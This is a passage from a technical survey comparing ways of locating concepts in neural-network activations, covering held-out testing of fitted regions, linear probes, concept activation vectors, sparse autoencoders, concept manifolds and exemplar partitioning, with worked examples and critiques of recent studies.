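Testing on held-out samples matters a great deal if someone wants to use the capsule as a detector or says that a region "belongs" to a concept, but not much if the capsule only summarizes where the concept's samples lie.

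### A protocol for testing a region

A better test keeps all samples from one document in the same set. Tokens from one document share a topic, a style and often the preceding text, so a random split can put near-copies in both the fitting set and the test set. If ten occurrences of "cell" come from the same biology article, for example, five may go into each set. For images, every crop or near-duplicate of a photograph should likewise stay in one set. Each set also needs several documents. With four equally long documents for fitting and one for testing, the test document has a one-in-five chance of containing the most extreme sample of all.

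Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, used a split of this kind to test conceptors, which are linear filters that keep the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrink the others. They fitted conceptors to opposing examples, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, while leaving out one whole group, such as a review domain or a political topic. They then measured how much of the difference between the two sides in the excluded group remained after projection onto the 20 leading directions.

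In Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted subspace retained 84.6% of the squared length of this difference for sentiment but only 57.7% for political stance. In OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 42.7% and 30.3%. Unlike capsule coverage, these percentages vary widely between concepts and models, so they can show where a fit fails to generalize. The test still needs a control, because if a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, a 20-dimensional subspace may retain much of any difference. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore also fitted subspaces to equal numbers of neutral sentences on the same topics. For sentiment and political leaning, the subspaces fitted to sentences that express the concept retained more of the difference in all 40 settings.

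For a concept with many members, researchers can also hold out an entire category. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) does this for concepts such as animals, countries and vehicles. Five of its ten splits leave out one category, such as mammals, and the other five leave out randomly chosen members. If a region fitted to birds and reptiles also contains mammals, that is much stronger evidence that the region covers animals in general than if it contains a few more birds.

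Researchers need to divide the fitting samples again, computing the axis from one part and setting the span and norm limits on the other, as in conformal prediction. With the usual 50 samples, this leaves only 25 for each step, which makes the axis less stable and lowers the expected coverage to about 0.89, so a larger sample would be better.

Negatives should include cases that are close to the concept. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), prompts about horses, ponies and donkeys produced neighbouring clusters of activations in the image generator Stable Diffusion, while prompts about castles produced a separate one. The prompts used the same 50 templates with only the concept word changed. A region for "horse" that excludes every castle might still contain every donkey. Random negatives would mostly be more like castles, so a test on them alone would make the region look more accurate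 than it is. False-positive rates for random and close negatives should be reported separately, since the first indicates how the region would do on ordinary data and the second indicates how specific it is.

A random-label control shows how much a region depends on the concept. Researchers draw as many random samples as the concept has, label them positive, and repeat the entire procedure. The expected coverage is still 0.94, and the false admission rate should also be about 0.94, because the negatives come from the same population. By this standard, the rate of 0.92 for image concepts in Qwen2-VL's language model is very poor, because regions fitted to the concepts exclude only about two more negatives in every hundred than regions fitted to random labels would.

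Random tokens are too weak a control for lexical concepts, because samples of almost any word lie close together in early layers. Comparing "dollar" with other words of similar frequency would show whether its region is unusual. Comparing different senses of one word would show whether the region depends on meaning as well as spelling.

Controls can also expose mistakes in other measures of coverage. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports that random sparse autoencoders scored higher on coverage than trained ones. It attributes this to the random autoencoders' directions, which spread out more widely and so enclose a larger region.

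Appapogu and colleagues ran a related control for location. They drew points from a fitted region, mixed them into a model's activations, and graded the resulting text for relevance, fluency, adherence to the prompt and variety. In the small Gemma-3-1B model, affine subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59 out of 2. Points scattered equally in all directions around the concept's average scored 1.39, so most of the result came from the location of the centre. The directions of the subspace mattered more in the three larger models, where the scattered points did substantially worse.

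Researchers should also report the full curve of coverage against false admissions, from the smallest region to the largest. For a cone, they only need to sort all test samples by their distance from the axis and record both rates as the span grows. For a capsule, they also have to widen the norm limits at the same time, for instance by moving the percentiles outwards. Readers can then compare different shapes at the same coverage, and those interested in rare concepts can look at the part of the curve where false admissions are below 1%.

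Finally, the whole procedure should be repeated with several random seeds, drawing new fitting samples, test samples and negatives each time. The coverage of a single capsule varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.046, so a difference between 0.92 for one concept and 0.98 for another could easily be due to chance. Splitting the same 100 samples in new ways helps less than drawing new ones, because any peculiarity of those 100 is present in every split.

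## Comparison with linear probes

A linear probe's boundary depends on both positive and negative examples, while a capsule's depends only on the positive ones. The two can therefore give opposite impressions of how well a network separates a concept, even on the same activations.

Tang and colleagues compared the capsule only with other shapes fitted to positive examples, such as balls and boxes. They mention probes as related work but report no probe results. A low disentanglement score could therefore mean that the network mixes the concept with others, or that it separates them in a way a capsule can't detect. Tang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and describe the score as partly "a characteristic of the underlying concept geometry".

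### A concept that a capsule misses

Adding noise and more dimensions to the earlier example, with clusters at (10, 1) and (10, −1), shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose activation vectors have 1,000 coordinates. The first is 10 for every sample, the second is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the rest are 0. Every coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

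A researcher fits a cone and a ball to 1,000 positives, then fits a probe to the same positives and 1,000 negatives. The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' means, and its boundary lies halfway between those means. The table gives approximate results for a typical fit, calculated for illustration and not taken from any of the cited papers.

| Region | New positives inside | Negatives inside |
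|---|---|---|
| Cone (the capsule's angle test) | 99.9% | 98% |
| Ball | 99.9% | 98% |
| Half-space (the probe) | 99.9% | 0.06% |
| Cone after subtracting the overall mean | 99.9% | 0.03% |

The cone's axis points almost entirely along the shared coordinate, so changing the second coordinate from 1 to −1 moves a sample only 0.2 along the axis, which is less than the noise. The noise in the other coordinates also widens the cone to about 47 degrees. The capsule's norm limits don't separate the groups either, because positives and negatives have the same typical length of 13.8. The disentanglement score would be about 0.505, close to the average for image concepts in Qwen2-VL, even though a flat boundary separates the groups almost perfectly.

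With only 50 samples from each group, the probe's error rises to about 0.8%. The cone becomes narrower and contains a little over half of the negatives, but it also leaves out more than a tenth of new positives.

Subtracting the average of all 2,000 samples moves the groups to 1 and −1 on the second coordinate and 0 on the first, so the axis points along the concept. The new cone reaches 89.7 degrees from its axis. A cone that reaches exactly 90 degrees is a half-space, because the condition 1 − a·x/‖x‖ ≤ 1 is the same as a·x ≥ 0. Centring therefore makes the cone very similar to the probe, and it uses the negatives to do so, because they contribute to the overall mean. Subtracting only the positives' mean would not work, because it would leave them scattered around the origin with no meaningful axis.

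The ball fails even though a shared offset does not affect it. Its radius has to cover the noise in all 1,000 directions, which adds about 90 to every sample's squared distance from the centre. The concept adds only 4 to the squared distance of negatives. The probe avoids this problem by measuring position along a single direction.

The capsule does better on inputs that resemble neither group. Suppose some new inputs have a first coordinate of 0 instead of 10 and a second coordinate of 1. The probe accepts nearly all of them, while the capsule rejects them because they lie almost at right angles to its axis.

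### Shared directions in real activations

Activation vectors that cluster around a common direction are called anisotropic. Tang and colleagues' results imply strong anisotropy in CLIP ViT-B/32. Its capsules have a mean span of at most 0.175, or 34 degrees, yet they contain roughly 77% of photographs without the concept. If 77% of vectors have a cosine of at least 0.825 with one axis, the average cosine with that axis over all vectors is at least 0.77 · 0.825 − 0.23, or about 0.4, even if the rest point in the opposite direction. For vectors spread evenly over all directions, the average would be close to 0.

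This is a rough inference, because the spans and the admission rates are averages over different sets of layers. Tang and colleagues did not measure the common direction, but they call representation spaces anisotropic when explaining why boxes fail. A large shared component is therefore plausible in this model, but nobody knows whether subtracting it would fix the results for the image concepts. Refitting the capsules to centred activations would be an easy way to test this.

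The same doubt applies to the conclusion that text concepts become more entangled in later layers. If the shared component grew with depth, capsules would contain more negatives even if the concepts stayed equally easy to separate. Training a probe at each layer would show whether the concepts do become harder to separate.

For steering, Tang and colleagues grouped samples by direction and subtracted the centre of one group from the centre of another, instead of using the capsule's axis. The subtraction cancels anything the groups share. This way of choosing a direction is much closer to a probe than to a capsule. Adding the difference between "dog" and "cat" changed a description of two dogs on a cushion into one of two cats. They show only a handful of examples and leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

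### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. It is the vector at right angles to the boundary of a linear probe trained to separate images that share a concept from random images. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replaced the training with two averages:

v ∝ mean of the positives − mean of all samples

FastCAV's boundary passes through the overall mean. A capsule's axis is also an average of the positives' directions, so the main difference is that FastCAV subtracts the overall mean. FastCAV is therefore an obvious baseline for capsules, and it takes hardly any more computation.

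Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives the best linear boundary only if the noise is the same in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for unequal noise by using the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Suppose the means differ by (1, 1) and the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 100. The plain difference gives an error of 46%, while the corrected direction (1, 0.01) gives 31%. But Σ is hard to estimate from a few samples in thousands of dimensions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the plain difference was more accurate in several models.

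FastCAV, which uses simple averages to find concept directions, was tested on eight image networks with 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time. In the seven networks where a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) could also be trained in reasonable time, FastCAV's average accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.95, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 for the trained classifier. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' directions was 0.81 to 0.90. On medical concepts in chest X-rays, FastCAV and two trained classifiers all scored 0.71 or 0.72. Simple averages therefore seem to capture most of what linear classifiers find. But the absolute accuracies on ordinary images may be too high, because the concept images came from one dataset and the random images from another, so a classifier could partly learn to recognize the dataset.

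A probe's direction, unlike a capsule's axis, also depends on which negatives the researchers choose. When the random images used as negatives were redrawn and the concept images kept fixed, the trained classifier's directions had average pairwise cosines of only 0.22 to 0.45. Some of this variation comes from randomness in training, and FastCAV's directions varied less, with average cosines of 0.60 to 0.83.

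### Predicting errors from a cloud's shape

Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 theory by Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky that models concept clouds as high-dimensional ellipsoids. The theory predicts how often a learner makes mistakes after seeing only a few examples, based on the clouds' radius, dimension and overlap. The learner uses the nearest-prototype rule, where each concept's prototype is the average of its examples. For two concepts, this rule is the same as the difference-in-means probe.

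A simplified version for two Gaussian clouds of the same shape shows why these quantities matter. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the ellipsoid's axes. The squared radius is R² = Σλᵢ, and the effective dimension is D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². If all the variances are equal, D is the number of axes, and if one variance dominates, D is close to 1. Let Δ be the distance between the centres and σ² the variance along the line that joins them. With m examples of each concept, the error is approximately

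Φ(−Δ²/(2√V)), where V = Δ²σ²(1 + 1/m) + (R⁴/D)(2/m + 1/m²)

and Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −t.

The first term of V describes the overlap of the clouds along the line between their centres, and no number of examples can remove it. The second comes from errors in the averages and shrinks as m grows. The shared offset of 10 doesn't appear anywhere, because only the distance between the centres matters. For the earlier example, Δ = 2, σ = 0.3, R² = 90 and D = 1,000, which gives these errors:

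| Examples of each concept | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

A higher dimension lowers the probe's error if the radius stays the same, because the noise in an average and the noise in a new sample are less likely to point the same way when there are many directions. If nearly all of the variance were in ten directions instead of 1,000, the error with 50 examples would be more than a third, even with the same σ. A capsule doesn't specify D or σ, so its span alone isn't enough to predict how well a probe will do.

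### When a half-space is not enough

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, note that training a network to tell classes apart does not make other concepts linearly separable. Their example is a network that recognizes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose it puts tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

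They therefore replaced the linear classifier with one based on similarity to examples. The similarity of two points h and h′ is κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²), which is 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A point's concept density is its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones. The simplest concept region contains every point with a positive density, though in practice a support vector machine weights each example separately. The region can have several separate pieces, and shifting the whole space doesn't change which points belong to it, unlike with a capsule.

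Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted each classifier to 200 positives and 200 negatives and tested it on 100 new samples. The concepts were four features of handwritten digits (such as loops), four types of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 visual attributes of birds. The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, however, the kernel classifier averaged 89% and the linear one 87%. The gap was larger in an Inception-v3, where the kernel classifier reached 93% in the next-to-last layer.

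Their explanation is that linear separation gets harder in later layers because those layers have fewer dimensions. The digit network's next-to-last layer has five dimensions. If each of the ten digits forms one tight cluster, a concept such as "loop" is a group of clusters. A theorem by Cover implies that a flat boundary in five dimensions can produce only 764 of the 1,024 possible divisions of ten points in general position. In nine or more dimensions, it can produce all of them. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the digit results are weak evidence that concepts in language models need curved boundaries.

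In their medical case study, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear boundary to find five grades of prostate cancer in a network that predicts mortality. It was between 90% and 100% accurate for every grade, so they did not need a nonlinear one. The grades may have been fairly easy to find, because doctors compute them from two scores that were among the network's inputs.

The paper also reports that its region scores correlate much more strongly than CAV scores with how common a concept is in each class (0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.52 to 0.74). But the two scores measure different things. The region score is the share of a class's samples that fall inside the region. The CAV score is the share for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for that class, which need not match how common the concept is. A fairer comparison would count the samples on the positive side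 of the linear boundary.

### Detection from a few tokens

Recent work on language models still gets good results from linear classifiers when it uses the right tokens. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token of an image or text by its dot product with a concept vector. Many tokens that annotators labelled with the concept scored no higher than unrelated tokens. In one image dataset, even at the best depth, only about 40% of tokens labelled with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it.

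They therefore used only the highest-scoring token and predicted that the concept was present if that token's score exceeded a threshold. The table compares this rule with alternatives for linear concept vectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The first three datasets contain images and the rest text.

| Dataset | Average over tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
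|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The rule beat the best alternative by 6 to 14 points on each dataset. It usually worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. Such a half-space covers few of the concept's tokens, but it is a good detector because most images with the concept contain at least one token above the threshold. A capsule fitted to all of the concept's tokens would have to include the many that look like unrelated tokens.

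The threshold is strict partly because each image contains many tokens. Suppose an image has 500 tokens and 2% of unrelated tokens exceed the threshold. If tokens were independent, almost every image without the concept would contain at least one token above the threshold. To keep false alarms below 10% of images, only about 0.02% of unrelated tokens could exceed it. Real tokens in one image are not independent, so the allowable rate is probably higher.

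Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. They analyse an idealized attention component that selects tokens by their concept score and adds its output along the same concept direction. Each time it is applied, the component multiplies the difference between any two tokens' scores by a factor greater than 1. If the scores are skewed upwards, the factor is larger for tokens that already score highly, which gives the distribution a long upper tail. Their proof does not show where the initial skew comes from.

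### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison would use the same fitting samples, negatives and test samples for every method, and would keep all samples from a document in the same set. It should include an ordinary capsule, a capsule fitted after centring, a difference-in-means probe and a trained linear classifier. Adding a kernel classifier would show whether a concept needs a curved boundary.

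Recall should also be the same for every method. Researchers can move each method's boundary until it admits 94% of a separate set of positives, which is the capsule's usual recall, and then compare how many negatives each method admits. In the example with 1,000 fitting samples, the original cone would admit about two thirds of the negatives and the probe fewer than one in a million.

Probes need control labels because they can fit chance patterns in the data. In 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 100 points in general position in any way, so perfect accuracy on the training samples is no evidence of a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, refits the classifier and counts how often it does as well as the original. They used 100 shuffles per concept for digits and heartbeats, and 25 for birds. Some of the bird classifiers failed the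 test in two of the layers.

For text, a harder control gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels by recognizing the words, and what it learns will carry over to new occurrences. If the probe is nearly as accurate on these random labels as on a real lexical concept, its success on the real concept may come from little more than recognizing words.

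Neither control detects negatives that differ from the positives in some irrelevant way. In a small text experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared sentences containing positive adjectives with sentences from poems, and their classifier was 87% accurate on new examples. A classifier that recognized only poetry might have done just as well. Sentences similar to the positives but without positive adjectives would have been better negatives. The test should also include a third group of inputs that resemble neither the positives nor the negatives, because a capsule's limits on direction and length are most likely to give it an advantage over a probe on these inputs.

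## Comparison with sparse dictionaries

Capsules and linear probes both need a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels. Each part of an SAE also implies a shape in representation space, so SAEs can be compared with fitted regions.

### From an encoder to a region

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary, called a feature, has an encoder vector wᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a score for every feature, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. A sparsity rule sets most scores to zero and leaves a few positive strengths aᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds x as x̂ = c + Σ aᵢdᵢ, where c is a fixed offset.

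Two sparsity rules are common. ReLU keeps every positive score, aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0), and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣaᵢ, where the second term pushes the strengths aᵢ towards zero. Top-K keeps only the positive scores among the k highest, so training doesn't need the second term.

A ReLU feature is active on the half-space where wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, which has the same shape as a probe's decision region. Several ReLU features are all active on an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which concepts these shapes can match. For a finite set of samples, one ReLU feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can. Several features together can do so only if no other sample lies in the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all its samples.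 Gärdenfors's convexity condition therefore also limits which concepts a ReLU dictionary can pick out.

Top-K features can have stranger regions, because whether a feature is active depends on its competitors. Suppose an SAE in the plane keeps the top two of three scores:

- z₁ = x₂
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1
- z₃ = −x₁ + x₂ + 1

Under ReLU, the first feature would be active on the whole upper half-plane. Under Top-K, it is active at (3, 2), where the scores are 2, 6 and 0, and at (−3, 2), where they are 2, 0 and 6. Halfway between them, at (0, 2), the scores are 2, 3 and 3, so only the other two features are active. The first feature's region is therefore two separate pieces, with a gap between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every SAE design assumes something about how a network encodes concepts, and that this assumption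 affects which concepts the SAE can detect.

These results concern what a dictionary could represent, but training may not find the right features. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked the features of trained SAEs by how well each matched a concept, then intersected the regions of the best ones. In a two-dimensional example where other clusters surround the concept, one ReLU feature reached an F1 of 0.41 and seven reached 0.89. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five ReLU features raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. For sentences from one-star reviews, three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59.

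With ReLU SAEs alone, 13 of the 15 image and text concepts scored best with several features. When Top-K SAEs were also allowed, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K feature, probably because competition with other features had already given that feature's region a useful shape. A single feature therefore doesn't necessarily have a simple region.

Zhang and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that correspond to a word's first letter. For each letter, they took the feature with the smallest region that contained 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The region roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The region for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the feature seems to respond to a "b" somewhere near the start. No short description captured it fully. One rule scored 0.93 on held-out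 tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so the held-out test again overstated the fit.

### The cones that dictionaries span

The decoder implies a different shape from the encoder. It adds up dictionary directions, each multiplied by a strength that is never negative, so its possible outputs without the offset form a polyhedral cone whose edges are dictionary directions. Unlike the cones found by intervention, this cone describes what the dictionary can reconstruct, so adding one of its vectors to an activation does not necessarily change the network's behaviour.

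*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* argues that concept bottleneck models define the same kind of cone. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses only those predictions to choose a class. It has one weight vector per concept, and its concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are never negative either. The parallel is loose, however, because an SAE's training adjusts its directions so that their combinations rebuild the activations, while a bottleneck model only reads its concepts from the activations. A researcher can define a cone for the bottleneck model after training, but the training itself does not use it.

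The comparison still leads to a concrete test. If an SAE has found the concepts that people care about, its cone should contain the bottleneck model's vectors. For each such vector v, the test finds non-negative coefficients that minimize

‖v − Σ αᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣαᵢ.

The containment score is the total squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by the total squared length of the originals. The paper's term for this score is coverage, but it is unrelated to held-out coverage. For example, with λ = 0, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild v = (3, 4) completely. The directions (1, 0) and (0, −1) can rebuild only (3, 0), because reaching the 4 would require a negative coefficient, so the score is 9/25 = 0.36.

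SAEs with random weights beat trained ones on this measure. The table gives the results for ImageNet with Top-K SAEs. R² is the share of the variation in the bottleneck model's concept scores that a linear map can predict from the SAE's strengths.

| Network | Containment, trained | Containment, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
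| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries' high containment is expected from geometry. These SAEs had twice as many directions as the space has dimensions. By Wendel's theorem, the cone of that many random directions fills the entire space with probability exactly one half. In 768 dimensions, 10% more directions make this practically certain. A cone that fills the space contains every vector, so the test would be almost impossible to fail without the penalty λ. Only the penalty makes the score informative, and it is evidently too weak, since random dictionaries still score high.

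This casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions, that ordinary ReLU SAEs and a variant called JumpReLU align best with human concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, the ReLU SAEs had containment scores of 0.58 to 0.75, far above the Top-K SAEs' 0.14 to 0.25, but random SAEs scored 0.65 to 0.75. Containment also rose with dictionary size, as it would if the added directions were random. The ReLU SAEs' R² of 0.90 to 0.98 is better evidence for the conclusion, because it is higher than the Top-K SAEs' (0.80 to 0.96) and the random ones' (0.71 to 0.85).

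Individual SAE features rarely match individual concepts. The paper mapped each feature to the bottleneck concept it correlated with most, then compared the 20 most active features and concepts on each image. For the trained Top-K SAEs, F1 was between 0.09 and 0.17, even where R² was as high as 0.96. The information about the labelled concepts is present in the SAE's activation strengths, but it is spread over many features.

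### Curved concepts

Spreading is expected if a concept is not a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts such as temperatures, colours or years, whose activations form a curve or curved surface. They call each such set of activations a manifold. Their model treats an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

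An SAE can represent such a set in three ways. Take a circle of points (2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ):

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features rebuilds every point. Here the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) suffice, with strengths that rise and fall as θ changes. (A circle centred on the origin would need at least three directions, because strengths can't be negative.)
- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the circle, so different features are active at different points.
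- In dilution, many features with overlapping stretches are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows if the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions is below 1/(2k − 1). For a concept in a plane, that limit is 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing the strengths. A trained encoder, which has to compute them in one step, may do worse.

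The first test used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Compact capture was best when the SAE used about four of its 512 features per point. The shapes shattered when it used fewer and were diluted when it used many more.

For a real model, they trained SAEs of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They then added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance in a manifold. The total variance explained kept growing well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's own dimension, then levelled off. The SAEs had preserved the curves but diluted them by spreading them over too many partly redundant features.

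The individual features are not always local pieces of a curve, though. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten. This looks more like splitting a number into its digits than dividing a timeline into sections.

Whether shattering counts as a failure also depends on the concept. Bhalla and colleagues steered activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" and saw the model's word probabilities change smoothly. But we would also expect a smooth change if the days were separate states, and Gupta and colleagues found evidence for separate states in the same model. If they are right, an SAE with one feature for each day describes the concept correctly, and a compact description of the circle would include points that have no meaning.

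To find the features that belong to one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, so the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other directly. Couplings are positive between features that jointly capture a manifold and negative between features that split it up, since one being active rules out the others. Diluted features have a mixture of positive and negative couplings. A coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two features help represent the same manifold.

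In a very small test, with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings grouped the features correctly. So did a simpler measure of how often features are active together. The cosine between decoder directions did not, which matters for earlier work because Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering directions. Applied to a full SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the couplings less distinct.

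They would prefer a method that treats the geometric object as the basic unit from the start. The most direct way is block sparsity. A block-sparse dictionary divides its directions into blocks of, say, three, and the sparsity rule keeps or drops a whole block at a time, for instance according to the length of its coefficient vector. Within a block, coefficients can take any sign, so one block of two directions can describe a complete circle, wherever its centre lies in that plane. The mixture of factor analyzers already does something similar with its regions and loadings. With block sparsity, however, someone has to choose the block size in advance, and a block that is too large can absorb unrelated concepts. Block sparsity also doesn't solve the problem of the separate days, because a two-dimensional block treats every point in its plane as equally valid.

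### Finding a named concept

When a concept already has labels, ordinary probes are an alternative to SAEs for detecting it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes/no datasets, which covered questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They built each SAE probe by training a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (a common linear probe) and nearest neighbours.

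For most of the comparisons, a method was chosen for each dataset by its score on validation data, once with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes among the options and once without, and the test results were compared. Picking the best SAE probe after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
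| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Selected for 14 of 113 datasets, average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with translated or altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

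Interpretable features don't necessarily generalize to changed inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

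Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues trace this partly to weak baselines. When both methods used only the last token of a text, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation in the text, they outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets. Giving the baselines a learned way to combine tokens cut this to 8.7%.

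An SAE feature is learned without labels, so it can't copy mistakes in them, which makes it useful for finding labelling errors. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that logistic regression identified many mislabelled sentences.

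The study is presented as one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not a final judgment of them. It tests whether SAEs improve detection, but SAEs could fail that test and still be good for suggesting what to detect.

### Regions around stored examples

A much cheaper kind of dictionary can be built by storing examples. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides representation space into regions around real activation vectors:

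1. Estimate a centre μ from a sample of activations, and set a distance threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances between pairs of them.
2. Subtract μ from each new activation and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Find the nearest stored example, or exemplar, by cosine distance.
4. If it is within the threshold, add the activation to that exemplar's region. Otherwise, store the activation as a new exemplar.
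5. Stop when a whole batch, typically about 16,000 activations, produces no new exemplar.

This is the nearest-prototype rule from the theory of conceptual spaces, applied to directions. The boundaries are again flat, but here they all pass through μ, so each region is a convex polyhedral cone with its tip at μ. As in a mixture of factor analyzers, even a very unusual activation falls into some region.

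The threshold determines the number of regions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a threshold at the 10th percentile gave 203 regions and one at the 1st percentile gave 20,295. Rumbelow says the method needs about a thousandth as many tokens as comparable SAEs.

The regions also depend on the order of the data. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 20 degrees and three activations point at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. If the one at 0 arrives first, it absorbs the one at 15, and the one at 30 starts a second region. If the one at 15 arrives first, it absorbs both of the others. Rumbelow rebuilt dictionaries with five different orders and matched their regions. She found that a region's stability depends on its size n and its coherence c, the length of the average of its members' unit vectors (the same quantity as ‖r̄‖ in the capsule fit, but computed after centring). Across orders, the average directions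 of matched regions had a mean cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 in the top fifth by log₁₀(nc²), compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth.

These regions mostly differ from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Rumbelow compared the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each region with the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each feature of a 16,000-feature SAE. With 203 regions, 18% to 20% of them matched an SAE feature with an F1 above 0.5, depending on whether the exemplar or the average represented the region. With 20,295 regions, the share was 7% to 11%. At most 6.7% of SAE features matched a region this well. The two methods may still capture much of the same information but divide it up differently.

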